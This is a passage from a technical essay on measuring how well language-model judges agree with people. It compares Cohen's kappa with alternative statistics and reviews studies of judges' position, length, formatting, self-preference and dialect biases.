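With only three people, σ is calculated from three kappas. If the human kappas are 0.79, 0.80 and 0.81, a judge with a kappa of 0.785 has a z of −1.8 and fails. If they are 0.70, 0.80 and 0.90, a judge with a kappa of only 0.72 has a z of −0.98 and passes. The more the human kappas vary, the easier the test is to pass, and adding more answers doesn't fix this.

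The published z-scores are also hard to reproduce. Han and colleagues give the average kappa between people as 0.801. Llama 3.1 70B has a kappa of 0.798, below that average, but a z-score of +0.61. Han and colleagues explain that the human average changes depending on which model joins the group, yet their formula for that average, μ, uses only the kappas between people, which a model can't affect. The kappas are easier to interpret. The four super-consistent judges scored between 0.804 and 0.813, at most 0.012 above the human average. That difference is smaller than the sampling margin of a single kappa on a set this size, which is roughly 0.02.

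### Is human agreement a ceiling?

A judge can agree with people more often than people agree with each other. Suppose that on every pair, 85% of people prefer one answer and 15% prefer the other. Two people chosen at random will agree 74.5% of the time, because sometimes only one of them is in the minority. A judge that always picks the more popular answer will agree with a random person 85% of the time. If the answer shown first wins half the time, kappa is 0.49 between two people and 0.70 between the judge and a person.

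How far a judge can go depends on how the disagreement is spread across pairs. Let p be the share of people who prefer the first answer on a given pair. If there are no ties and the labels are balanced overall, human–human kappa is the average of (2p − 1)² over all pairs. The highest possible kappa between a judge and individual people is the average of |2p − 1|. It follows that

κ(people) ≤ highest κ(judge) ≤ √κ(people)

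The lower limit applies when people are unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest. A judge can't do better than chance on the split pairs, so it can't agree with people more often than they agree with each other. The upper limit applies when people split by the same uneven margin on every pair, as in the 85% example.

On MT-Bench, two people agreed on 81% of first-turn comparisons without ties, which is a kappa of about 0.62. The best possible judge would therefore agree with individual people on between 81% and 89% of comparisons. GPT-4's 85% in 2023 is in the middle of that range, though it covers a slightly different set of votes. GPT-4 could therefore beat the human figure without noticing anything that people had missed.

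Calderon and colleagues prove that, in their test, a judge that always gives the labellers' majority label represents the other labellers at least as well as any left-out labeller does, on every item. This holds even when the majority is wrong.

A judge that agrees with people more than they agree with each other may therefore be more reliable than a person, or it may just reproduce the most common opinion. Which is true depends on whether the people in the minority were careless or had good reasons for their choice. Han and colleagues offer both explanations for their super-consistent judges and acknowledge that they can't tell from their benchmark which is right. To find out, they propose testing the judges on material with unambiguous correct answers, where a judge that is more reliable than people should also be more accurate. They suggest that super-consistent judges may suit standardised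 tests or compliance checks, while human-like judges may be better for content moderation or creative work.

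## When does kappa mislead, and what could replace it?

Two people can agree on almost every item and still have a kappa close to zero if nearly all the items get the same label. Researchers call this the prevalence paradox because it depends on how common each label is. Feinstein and Cicchetti (1990) described it in *High agreement but low Kappa*, and statisticians have argued since about whether kappa or the data is at fault.

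### High agreement, kappa near zero

*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026), a study of how AI agents reason, reports an example of the paradox. A language model labelled the steps in the agents' records, for example as a hypothesis or a test, and the links between steps. Three experts checked a sample of these labels. Pairs of experts agreed on 92.6% of them on average, but kappa was only 0.067.

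In one comparison, two experts checked the same 415 steps and agreed on 98.8%, with a kappa of −0.006. Apart from which expert is which, only one table of counts fits those figures:

| | Other expert: correct | Other expert: wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One expert: correct | 410 | 3 |
| One expert: wrong | 2 | 0 |

One expert rejected two annotations and the other rejected three, with no overlap. If they had picked those annotations at random, they would also have agreed about 98.8% of the time, so kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is close to zero. Kappa also depends here on very few items. If both experts had rejected just one of the five disputed annotations, raw agreement would have risen only to 99.0%, but kappa would have jumped to 0.33.

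The same imbalance affects another of the paper's comparisons. The experts agreed with the model's annotations 95.7% of the time, more often than they agreed with each other. This is not necessarily a point in the model's favour, because two experts who each accept about 96% of the annotations and reject different ones will agree with each other only about 92% of the time.

*Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* shows how the shares of "yes" and "no" labels can change kappa even when raw agreement stays the same. Two examiners gave the same yes-or-no rating to 53 of 60 eyes, or 88%. They agreed on "yes" for 52 eyes and on "no" for only one, and kappa was 0.18. The paper then changed the table to 27 agreements on "yes" and 26 on "no", with the same number of disagreements, and kappa rose to 0.77.

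### When every label is the same

Kappa misleads most on unshuffled RewardBench pairs, where every reference label is "first". A judge that makes one mistake in 1,000 pairs gets the same kappa, 0, as one that makes 500. Before testing the newest judges, Norman and colleagues predicted that no kappa on RewardBench would exceed 0.05. After they shuffled the answers, the lowest kappa was 0.62. They count their prediction as refuted, although it depended on the reference labels all being the same, which was no longer true after the shuffle.

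Shuffling works because "first" and "second" describe only the order in which the answers appear. Suppose a judge picks the better answer in 92% of pairs, wherever it appears. If the better answer always comes first, kappa is 0. If a shuffle puts it second in half the pairs, chance agreement is 0.5 and kappa is 0.84, although the judge prefers the same answers as before. The split doesn't have to be exactly even. A random shuffle of RewardBench's 2,981 pairs will nearly always put the better answer first in 48% to 52% of them, which keeps chance agreement close to 0.5.

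Shuffling the items doesn't change kappa when the labels describe the items themselves. In *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), a study of AI harms that draws on social media comments, kappa was 0 in some subsets because one of the two annotators gave every item the same label. The paper therefore reports raw agreement and another statistic, Gwet's AC1, alongside kappa.

### Other ways to allow for chance

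Most proposed replacements keep kappa's formula and change only the estimate of chance agreement, pₑ. Cohen's pₑ is the agreement expected if each rater guessed on every item, using each label as often as they actually did.

Scott's pi instead uses the average of the two raters' label shares. If qᵢ is that average for label i, then

pₑ = Σ qᵢ²

Thakur and colleagues preferred Scott's pi because Cohen's estimate of chance agreement adjusts for differences in how often the raters use each label, and those differences are part of what they wanted to measure. A judge that labels answers "correct" far more often than people do should score lower for it. However, it is unclear from their paper which statistic they calculated, because one appendix gives Scott's estimate and another gives Cohen's under the name of Scott's pi.

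The prevalence-adjusted kappa, often called PABAK (the full name is prevalence- and bias-adjusted kappa), ignores the label shares altogether. Guessing raters choose each of the k available labels equally often, so

pₑ = 1/k

With two labels, this makes the adjusted kappa equal to 2pₒ − 1, so it gives the same information as the percentage of raw agreement, on a different scale.

Gwet (2008) proposed AC1 in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*. It answers an objection set out in *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet's Chance Agreement Model*: real raters don't guess on every item. If they call most cases positive, they may have correctly recognised that most cases are positive, and kappa gives them no credit for that. In Gwet's model, raters know the label of some items and guess on the rest, choosing each label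 equally often. The formula estimates how much they guess from how evenly they use the labels:

share of guessing = Σ qᵢ(1 − qᵢ) / (1 − 1/k)

Guesses match with probability 1/k, so

pₑ = Σ qᵢ(1 − qᵢ) / (k − 1)

In the 100-pair table used earlier to explain kappa, the average shares were 0.43, 0.41 and 0.16. The estimated share of guessing is 0.62 / 0.67 = 0.93, and a third of that is 0.31. Raw agreement was 0.67, so AC1 = (0.67 − 0.31) / (1 − 0.31) = 0.52.

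The next table compares all four statistics on those 100 pairs and on the two experts' 415 steps:

| Statistic | How raters guess | Chance agreement, 100 pairs | Score, 100 pairs | Chance agreement, 415 steps | Score, 415 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen's kappa | On every item, each with their own label shares | 0.376 | 0.47 | 0.988 | −0.006 |
| Scott's pi | On every item, with shared label shares | 0.379 | 0.47 | 0.988 | −0.006 |
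| Prevalence-adjusted kappa | On every item, all labels equally likely | 0.333 | 0.51 | 0.500 | 0.976 |
| Gwet's AC1 | On some items, all labels equally likely | 0.311 | 0.52 | 0.012 | 0.988 |

The choice makes little difference on the 100 pairs, but on the 415 steps it determines whether the experts appear to have agreed almost perfectly or no better than chance.

AC1 reaches 0.988 because the experts marked nearly everything as correct, and the formula assumes that raters with such lopsided labels rarely guess. That may be true of experts, but the labels don't prove it, because a careless rater who accepts everything without reading it would produce nearly the same share of each label as a careful rater who finds almost nothing wrong.

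As a result, AC1 usually stays close to raw agreement. *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1* found this for diagnoses of personality disorders, where one pair of raters had a kappa of 0 and an AC1 of 0.89 for the same disorder. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), scientists assessed individual comments from reviews of research papers. Two scientists agreed 83.9% of the time on whether a comment had enough evidence behind it, across 353 comments by human reviewers. Kappa was 0.06, which is "slight" agreement on Landis and Koch's scale, while AC1 was 0.81, which is "almost perfect". The two statistics were much closer when the scientists rated each comment's significance on a three-grade scale, with a kappa of 0.31 and an AC1 of 0.44.

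### Five coefficients that are one number

Researchers sometimes report correlation coefficients alongside kappa. When there are two labels and each rater uses both, Pearson's, Spearman's and Kendall's coefficients all equal phi. Rao and Callison-Burch point out that the Matthews correlation coefficient does too.

Phi and kappa differ only in how they scale the same quantity. Let a be the share of pairs on which people choose the first answer and b the judge's share, and let A = a(1 − b) and B = b(1 − a). Then

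κ / φ = 2√(AB) / (A + B)

This ratio is 1 when a = b and falls as the judge's label shares move away from people's. If people choose the first answer half the time and the judge chooses it 90% of the time, A is 0.05, B is 0.45 and the ratio is 0.6. If the judge instead chooses it 60% of the time, the ratio is 0.98 and the two statistics are almost identical.

None of this carries over neatly when ties add a third label. Phi has no standard version for such a table, and the correlations no longer always match one another.

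Rao and Callison-Burch also surveyed 24 papers on language-model judges and found that few explained how they handled ties, refusals and invalid outputs. Their checklist has 11 recommendations, most of which need only counts that the researchers already have. A paper should first name the type of label, such as a yes-or-no decision, a preference or a score. It should then give accuracy along with kappa, at most one of the five equivalent coefficients, and the table of counts. It should also report how common ties and unusable verdicts were, how the researchers handled them and, if they dropped any, what share of the items remained. If the paper uses a weighted statistic, it should list the weights.

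When a judge checks several criteria, papers should also say whether they pooled all the decisions or averaged the kappas for each criterion. Pooling can give a much higher kappa, because an easy criterion with balanced labels can hide a low kappa on a hard one whose labels are nearly all the same. If all the labels for a criterion are the same, papers should give the counts and mark kappa as not available, instead of dropping the criterion or recording a zero. For a panel of judges, they should choose one measure of agreement and publish each judge's table.

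### Balanced accuracy and Youden's J

Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) argue in *Balanced Accuracy* that researchers should stop measuring agreement when the right labels are known. They study the case where developers use a judge to check single answers, for example for safety violations, and then compare how often different models break the rules.

Suppose a model breaks the rules in a share x of its answers. The judge catches a share TPR of the violations (the true positive rate) and wrongly flags a share FPR of the acceptable answers (the false positive rate). The violation rate it reports is

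y = TPR × x + FPR × (1 − x)

If two models' true rates differ by Δx, the reported rates differ by

Δy = (TPR − FPR) × Δx

TPR − FPR is Youden's J, a statistic from medical testing. A judge with a J of 0.6 shrinks a real difference of 10 percentage points to 6. Balanced accuracy is (J + 1) / 2, which equals the average of the judge's accuracy on violations and its accuracy on acceptable answers. Apart from sampling error, neither J nor balanced accuracy depends on how common violations are in the test set.

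In one of their examples, 83 of 1,000 answers are violations. Judge A catches 76% of them and correctly passes 85% of the acceptable answers. Judge B catches 57% and passes 92%. Judge B has the higher raw accuracy, 90% against 85%, but judge A has the higher J, 0.61 against 0.49. Kappa, calculated from the counts, is also higher for judge B, at 0.42 against 0.38.

J overstates Judge A's advantage, though. Judge A flags more answers overall, so its reported rates vary more from sample to sample. At this violation rate, the expected difference between two models, relative to its sampling error, is about the same with either judge. Collot and colleagues also ran 100,000 simulations of choosing among three judges to rank five models. They picked the best judge in 75% of the simulations using balanced accuracy and in 68% using raw accuracy. They didn't test kappa this way.

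With three labels, balanced accuracy is the average of the judge's accuracy on each label. In the 100-pair table, the judge matched 80% of the person's "A" labels, 75% of the "B" labels and 25% of the ties, so its balanced accuracy is 60%, compared with a raw agreement of 67%. Balanced accuracy is lower because the 20 ties count as much as the 40 "A" pairs or the 40 "B" pairs.

J treats one set of labels as the truth, so it suits JudgeBench, where each pair has a known right answer, better than MT-Bench, where the labels are people's opinions. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* draws the same distinction, calling agreement with a gold standard validity and agreement between raters reliability.

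### Is a low kappa wrong?

Kappa's defenders reply that a low value is often right when nearly every item has the same label. Raters can then agree on most items without being able to tell the two kinds apart, and the data may contain too few rare items to show whether they can. For example, the 98.8% agreement between the two experts who checked 415 steps is good evidence that they found few mistakes in the model's annotations, but it is no evidence that they could agree on which annotations were mistaken. Balanced accuracy supports the same conclusion, since each expert scores about 50%, which is chance level, when the other's labels are taken as the truth.

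Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2025) read kappa this way in *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs*. They had three small language models decide whether a medical chatbot's answers recommended lab tests or a specialist. Nearly all the labels were "no". The AC1 values below are calculated from the published agreement figures:

| Judges compared | Raw agreement | Kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
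| Llama and OLMo | 97.6% | 0.000 | 0.98 |
| Llama and Qwen | 96.2% | 0.000 | 0.96 |
| OLMo and Qwen | 96.2% | 0.375 | 0.96 |

These figures are consistent with Llama saying "yes" to almost none of the answers, OLMo to 2.4% and Qwen to 3.8%, with OLMo and Qwen both saying "yes" to 1.2%. In that case, Llama's agreement with OLMo is just the share of answers to which OLMo said "no". Kappa is higher for OLMo and Qwen, which said "yes" to some of the same answers, than for either of them paired with Llama, whereas raw agreement and AC1 are highest for a pair that includes Llama.

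Feinstein and Cicchetti's other paradox also looks more reasonable on inspection. With lopsided labels, kappa can be higher when two raters use the labels in different proportions than when they use them alike, even if raw agreement is the same. Suppose people prefer the first answer in 70 of 100 pairs and the second in 30, and two judges each agree with them on 70 pairs:

| | Judge A | Judge B |
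|---|---|---|
| Times it picks the first answer | 70 | 40 |
| Right when people prefer the first | 55 of 70 | 40 of 70 |
| Right when people prefer the second | 15 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Kappa | 0.29 | 0.44 |
| Prevalence-adjusted kappa | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| AC1 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.64 | 0.79 |

Judge A uses each label exactly as often as people do, but has a lower kappa than judge B. Much of judge A's agreement with people comes from choosing the common label often, and it does no better than a coin flip when people prefer the second answer. Judge B agrees with people on all of those pairs. Judge B also has a higher balanced accuracy, but judge A has a higher AC1.

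The defence has a limit, because a kappa near zero can mean either that the raters can't tell the items apart or that the sample has too few rare items to show that they can. Kappa alone doesn't distinguish the two cases. A better remedy is to label more rare items. Switching to AC1 doesn't help, because it adds no information about them.

### How much of this matters for pairwise benchmarks?

Most of the dispute disappears on a pairwise benchmark with shuffled answers and no ties. If the reference labels split evenly, kappa, the prevalence-adjusted kappa and Youden's J are all equal to 2 × accuracy − 1, whatever the judge does. The other statistics stay close to them unless the judge strongly favours one position:

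| Statistic | Judge picks the first answer 60% of the time | Judge picks the first answer 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 70% | 60% |
| Kappa, prevalence-adjusted kappa and J | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Scott's pi | 0.39 | 0.05 |
| AC1 | 0.41 | 0.31 |
| Phi | 0.41 | 0.33 |

The choice of statistic matters a good deal for the judge in the last column, but the 90% is a much clearer warning than any of the scores.

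Shuffling can also hide a different imbalance. Suppose every pair contains one answer from a strong model and one from a weak model, and people prefer the strong model's answer 90% of the time. A judge that recognises the strong model's style and always picks its answer has a kappa of 0.80 if the labels are "first" and "second". If the labels are "strong model" and "weak model", its kappa is 0, because it always gives the same label. Both figures are correct, but only the lower one shows that the judge can't tell when the weak model has done better. Researchers who compare the same two models throughout should calculate kappa both ways.

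The old dispute over kappa now applies mainly to ties, because shuffling the answers doesn't change how many ties there are. On the FiRE translation benchmark, people rated 70% of English-to-Chinese pairs as ties for consistency of style. Suppose that 70 of 100 pairs are ties and the other 30 are split evenly between the two answers. One judge labels 60 of the 70 ties correctly and picks the answer people preferred on 15 of the other 30 pairs, using each label as often as people do. Its kappa is 0.46 and its AC1 is 0.67. A judge that calls every pair a tie has a kappa of 0 but an AC1 of 0.65.

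## Does agreement with people show that a judge is fair?

Kappa can't show whether a judge is fair, because it counts disagreements without regard to whom they favour. Suppose two chatbots, X and Y, answer the same 100 questions, and people prefer X's answer on 50 and Y's on the other 50. Two judges each agree with people on 80 pairs:

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreements that favour X | 10 | 20 |
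| Disagreements that favour Y | 10 | 0 |
| Pairs that X wins | 50 | 70 |
| Kappa | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Judge A's mistakes cancel out, so it ranks the chatbots as people do. Judge B makes chatbot X look far better than chatbot Y, although people like them equally.

A researcher can find this lean by counting which way the disagreements go. When people like both chatbots equally often and the judge has no lean, each disagreement is as likely to favour one as the other. Among 20 disagreements, a split of 15 to 5 or more uneven would then happen only about 4% of the time. The same count works for any feature that might sway a judge, such as an answer's position, its length or the model that wrote it.

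### Position bias and repeated verdicts

In their study of 21 judges, Norman and colleagues also tested for position bias. They showed every MT-Bench pair in both orders, so a judge with no preference for either position should choose the first answer about half the time. They define position bias as how far the share of first-answer choices is from one half. They also ran most of the judges three to five times on the same pairs and calculated test–retest reliability as Krippendorff's alpha between the runs.

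| Judge | Kappa with people | Test–retest reliability | Conflict rate | Position bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.406 | 0.992 | 18.9% | 0.192 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.437 | 0.988 | 12.2% | 0.125 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.511 | 0.977 | 3.5% | 0.038 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.489 | 0.958 | 3.8% | 0.004 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.430 | 0.888 | 18.1% | 0.020 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.447 | – | – | 0.002 |

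Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash had nearly equal kappas, but Pro had the smallest position bias of all 21 judges and Flash had the second largest.

Qwen 3 8B had the largest position bias but also repeated its own verdicts most reliably. Both can be true because a bias can be consistent. A judge that always chose the longer answer would give the same verdicts every time, whichever answers were better. Running a judge several times and taking a majority vote removes random mistakes but leaves consistent ones. On JudgeBench, Qwen's test–retest reliability was 0.979, although it was wrong on about 35% of pairs.

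Qwen and MiniMax M2.7 had almost the same conflict rate, but MiniMax's position bias was only about a tenth as large. MiniMax's reversals must have gone in both directions, and its lower test–retest reliability suggests that many were random. Repeated runs would help MiniMax much more than Qwen.

Taken literally, a position bias of 0.192 means that Qwen chose one position about 69% of the time, which doesn't fit its conflict rate of 0.189. If a judge declares no ties and its verdicts conflict on a share c of pairs, it can choose the first answer at most ½ + c/2 of the time, because each consistent pair contributes one first choice and one second choice. For Qwen, that limit is about 59%, or 0.095 from one half. The published biases for Qwen and Gemini 2.5 Flash would fit almost exactly if they were the difference between the two positions' shares, which is twice the distance from one half.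 The order of the judges would be the same either way.

These figures also come from one prompt template, with reasoning mostly switched off. Changing either could change a judge's position bias, as different prompts did in the 2023 swap experiment. The published biases are absolute values, so they don't show which position each judge favoured.

The measured bias also depends on the choice of pairs. Soumik measured position bias with pairs of identical answers and found at most 0.04 for five judges, including Gemini 2.5 Flash. Identical answers are an easy test because the judge can detect that they match and call a tie. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues found that judges always called identical answers a tie but often changed their verdicts on answers that were merely similar.

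Some older open models have a much stronger position bias. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) tested judges from four model families released in 2024. When the answers were swapped, verdicts conflicted on 55% of pairs overall and 79% for Gemma 2. Random error alone can't explain rates above 50%. If a judge picks the answer it prefers with probability p each time, regardless of order, its verdicts conflict on 2p(1 − p) of pairs, which is never more than half. A judge that ignores the answers' content and picks the first with probability q conflicts on q² + (1 − q)² of pairs, which matches Gemma's 79% when q is about 0.88.

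### Length and formatting

In 2023, Zheng and colleagues separated length from quality by padding 23 answers that contained numbered lists. They had GPT-4 reword each list without adding information, then put the result before the original list. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each preferred the padded version in 21 of 23 cases, while GPT-4 preferred it in two.

Norman and colleagues instead calculated the correlation between the two answers' difference in length and the verdict on ordinary MT-Bench pairs. It was below 0.011 for all 21 judges, and they conclude that length bias has become much less of a practical concern, at least with their prompt.

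A near-zero correlation between length and a judge's verdicts doesn't rule out length bias, because it averages over all the pairs. A judge that favours long essays and short maths solutions could score zero. The correlation also doesn't separate length from quality. In the MT-Bench example about bond purchases, the longer answer was much better, and if that is common, a good judge should show a clear positive correlation. The judge's correlation should therefore be compared with the correlation for people's verdicts on the same pairs.

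The values may be implausibly small for judges that agree with people so often. One possible cause is that each pair was judged in both orders. If the length difference always refers to the original order but the verdict refers to the order shown, the two halves of the data cancel out, and any consistent judge gets a correlation close to zero.

Soumik tested five of the same judges with a method closer to the 2023 one. Each of 50 pairs contained an answer and an expanded version, nearly three times as long on average, that added elaboration but no new facts. The length score is the share of pairs on which the judge preferred the longer version minus the share on which it preferred the shorter:

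| Judge | Correlation with length, Norman and colleagues | Length score, Soumik |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0011 | +0.44 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.0025 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.0009 | +0.24 |
| GPT-4o | 0.0031 | −0.04 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.0035 | −0.12 |

With only 50 pairs, each score has a margin of error of up to about 0.28, so the last three could be zero. But Llama and Gemini 2.5 Pro clearly favoured the padded answers despite their near-zero correlations. All five judges usually favoured longer answers when the extra length was useful. When Soumik cut complete answers to about 40% of their length, the judges preferred the full version at least 88% of the time.

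The newest judges still tend to rank longer answers higher. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, rank one another's answers to 620 questions from doctors. Answers twice as long ranked an average of 1.31 places higher out of eight, after adjusting for which model wrote them and where they appeared. This may not be bias, because the judges were told to reward completeness. The preference for longer or shorter text can also differ between tasks. In Arif and colleagues' study of CVs and career advice, DeepSeek-R1 chose the shorter text in 55% to 77% of comparisons.

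Formatting had a larger effect than length in Soumik's tests. The judges compared the same content as plain prose and in markdown, which adds headings, bullet points and bold type. On 30 of these pairs, two people preferred the markdown version 57% of the time on average. GPT-4o chose it 53% of the time, but the other four judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time. The sample is small, but the comparison is good because it measures the judges' preference against people's instead of assuming that people have none.

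### Do judges favour their own answers?

Researchers have long suspected that judges favour text they wrote themselves, a tendency called self-preference. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4's answers won 10% more often when GPT-4 was the judge than when people were, and Claude-v1's won 25% more often when Claude-v1 was the judge. But both judges also favoured some other models, and GPT-3.5 didn't favour itself, so the researchers drew no conclusion about self-preference.

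The main difficulty is that a strong model may prefer its own answers because they are better. In *Beyond the Surface*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) therefore compared a judge's scores for its own answers with scores from a more trusted source, and counted only the excess as self-preference.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* that this still isn't enough. A judge that answered a question wrongly probably finds the question hard, so it may vote for its own wrong answer out of confusion. To separate confusion from self-preference, they replaced the judge's answer with an equally wrong one from another model and checked whether the judge was less likely to vote for it. On exam questions, Llama 3.1 8B gave its own wrong answers a 35.5% chance of being the better one, only 0.3 points more than it gave other models' wrong answers. Llama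 3.3 70B gave its own wrong answers a 65.4% chance, 23.3 points more than it gave other models'. On average, confusion explained about 90% of the self-preference that earlier methods had measured. The models tested were mostly from 2024 or earlier.

Awuni and colleagues tested whether judges favour their own model family. Win rates also depend on the quality of the answers, so a judge can favour its own family and still give it fewer than half the wins. The Qwen judge gave Qwen's answers 62% of the available wins, while judges from the other three families gave them 54%. The Yi judge gave Yi's answers just under 50%, while judges from the other families gave them 42%. Qwen and Yi therefore each gained about eight points from having their own judge. Gemma also gained about eight points, and Llama about three. The effect remained when the researchers used human labels to control for quality,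 though their two labellers agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.48.

The gain also seems to depend on familiarity. On average, each word or word fragment was about twice as predictable to judges in their own family's answers as in other families' answers. Controlling for predictability reduced the statistical effect of family by 61%. This doesn't prove that predictability causes the preference, because the same features could make a text both more predictable to the judge and more likely to be preferred.

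Ansari and colleagues found a larger effect in newer models. They compared the rank each judge gave its own answer with the average rank the seven other judges gave it. Every judge ranked its own answer higher, by 1.22 places on average. The gap was 2.94 places for GPT-5.6 Sol, 0.97 for Claude Opus 5 and 0.32 for Qwen 3.8 27B. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answers above 99.4% of competing answers, but they deserved most of that advantage by the other judges' standards, since they also had the best average rank overall.

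Comparing judges on the same answer rules out the explanation that a judge merely wrote better answers, but it doesn't show which judge is right. GPT-5.6 Sol might notice real merits that the other judges miss, and Ansari and colleagues hadn't finished the physician review that could settle this.

Self-preference may disappear when an answer carries no trace of a model's writing style. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten models each choose 20 story ingredients from a fixed list of 200 sentences, then rate their own and one another's selections on a seven-point scale. Kimi K2.6 rated its own selections more than a point higher than the rest, but nearly every other judge rated them highly too. Self-preference averaged 0.003 points after controlling for quality and for how strict each judge was, and leaving out two judges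 that gave almost everything the same scores. Individual judges varied somewhat, with some favoring their own selections and others favoring those of other models.

Chae and colleagues then labelled each selection as the judge's own or another model's, sometimes falsely. Selections labelled as the judge's own scored about 0.4 points higher, whoever had made them. When Ansari and colleagues revealed the models' names, self-preference instead fell slightly. The difference may come from the wording, because "your own selection" identifies the work as the judge's own, while a model's name does so only if the judge can match that name to itself. Hiding authorship is a sensible precaution, but it doesn't remove a preference for familiar writing.

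A bias of this size hardly affects kappa. In the example with chatbots X and Y, X gains eight points if the judge picks X in 14 of the 20 disagreements and Y in the other six, but kappa stays at 0.60.

### Mistakes that judges and people share

So far, people's labels have served as the standard for measuring a judge's lean. This fails if the labellers lean the same way. Suppose each of 100 pairs has one correct answer, and labellers get 15 wrong, mostly because the wrong answer sounds more confident. One judge makes few mistakes, and another tends to fall for the same confident answers as the labellers:

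| | Careful judge | Judge that shares the labellers' mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong verdicts | 5 | 15 |
| Wrong verdicts that match a wrong label | 0 | 12 |
| Agreement with the labels | 80% | 94% |
| Kappa, with evenly split labels | 0.60 | 0.88 |

The careful judge is right more often but has a much lower kappa. High agreement between labellers wouldn't reveal the problem, because people who make the same mistake agree with each other.

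*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) gives evidence that labellers do make such mistakes. The researchers had models answer prompts either cautiously or with authority. Paid online workers marked factual errors in the answers, and the researchers carefully checked a sample of 300 themselves. The workers missed more errors in the assertive answers. Other workers' ratings of the answers' overall quality had a correlation of 0.68 with ratings of assertiveness. The correlation doesn't show which caused the other, since better answers may naturally sound more assured.

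In another test, the workers saw some answers that belonged to a different prompt. They marked these answers as less factual, although they had been told to judge factual accuracy regardless of the prompt. A poor overall impression seems to have affected how they judged the details. The size of these effects today is uncertain, because the answers came from 2023 models and specialists with more time might do better.

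To detect mistakes that a judge shares with people, researchers need a standard that doesn't depend on the same impressions, such as an answer key, a test that runs the code, or experts who check each claim. JudgeBench's correctness labels provide such a standard for questions with a checkable answer.

A reasonable reply is that many pairs have no objectively correct answer. For a birthday poem or a friendly email, the benchmark is meant to measure people's preferences. A judge that predicts their preference for a warm tone or a tidy layout is then working as intended, and a researcher who calls that preference a bias is only substituting their own taste for other people's.

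This reply holds for matters of taste, but not for preferences that rest on a factual mistake. Someone who chooses a confident medical answer because they believe it would presumably change their mind if they learned it was false. Most prompts involve both taste and fact, and a single label doesn't show which one decided the choice.

Even on matters of taste, a judge can exaggerate what people prefer. Suppose that for every answer, 57% of people prefer the markdown version. A judge would agree with them most often by choosing markdown every time, so it would get a higher kappa by turning a slight majority into a unanimous preference.

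### Dialect, language and identity

A judge can treat social groups unfairly in two ways. It can be less accurate on one group's texts, or it can mark them down when comparing them with another group's. The two need separate tests, because a judge might be equally accurate within each group and still favour one over the other.

*Fairness or Fluency?* tests judges on pairs of answers in the same language and in different languages. In same-language pairs, Zhou and colleagues found that judges did consistently better in European languages than in African ones, especially on cultural subjects. In mixed pairs, judges preferred English and other major languages, and predictable wording explained only part of this preference. Fu and Liu (2025), in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, report that judges give inconsistent verdicts on the same material in different languages, and do worst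 in languages with little training data.

Some of the clearest evidence on dialect comes from reward models, not from chat models prompted to judge. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested reward models on texts in African American Language and versions in White Mainstream English. The models matched human preferences about 4% less accurately on the African American Language texts, and often scored those texts lower. Chat models used as judges may well behave similarly, since developers often train them with reward models, but researchers would need to test that separately.

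An overall kappa can hide a large gap in agreement between groups. Suppose a benchmark has 900 pairs in a standard dialect, where the judge agrees with people 85% of the time, and 100 in another dialect, where it agrees only 55% of the time. If the labels are evenly split, kappa is 0.70 for the first group and 0.10 for the second. Overall agreement is 82% and kappa is 0.64, which gives little sign that the judge is close to guessing on a tenth of the pairs.

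Reporting kappa for each group solves this only if each group has enough pairs. A hundred pairs are enough to reveal the gap in this example, but not a gap of four percentage points. At around 70% agreement, comparing two separate sets of pairs would require about 1,000 pairs in each to reduce the margin of error to four points. Showing the judge the same content in both dialects would require fewer pairs. If the labellers themselves mark down a dialect, a judge that does the same will agree with them more often.

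There is even less evidence on gender, religion and race for judges that compare pairs. Arif and colleagues report kappas of 0.67 to 0.78 between DeepSeek-R1 and people on CVs and advice written for different groups. But the texts had been anonymised, and 87 of the 90 that people checked had no trace of identity left, so the kappas can't show how the judge would treat the same texts with the identities left in.
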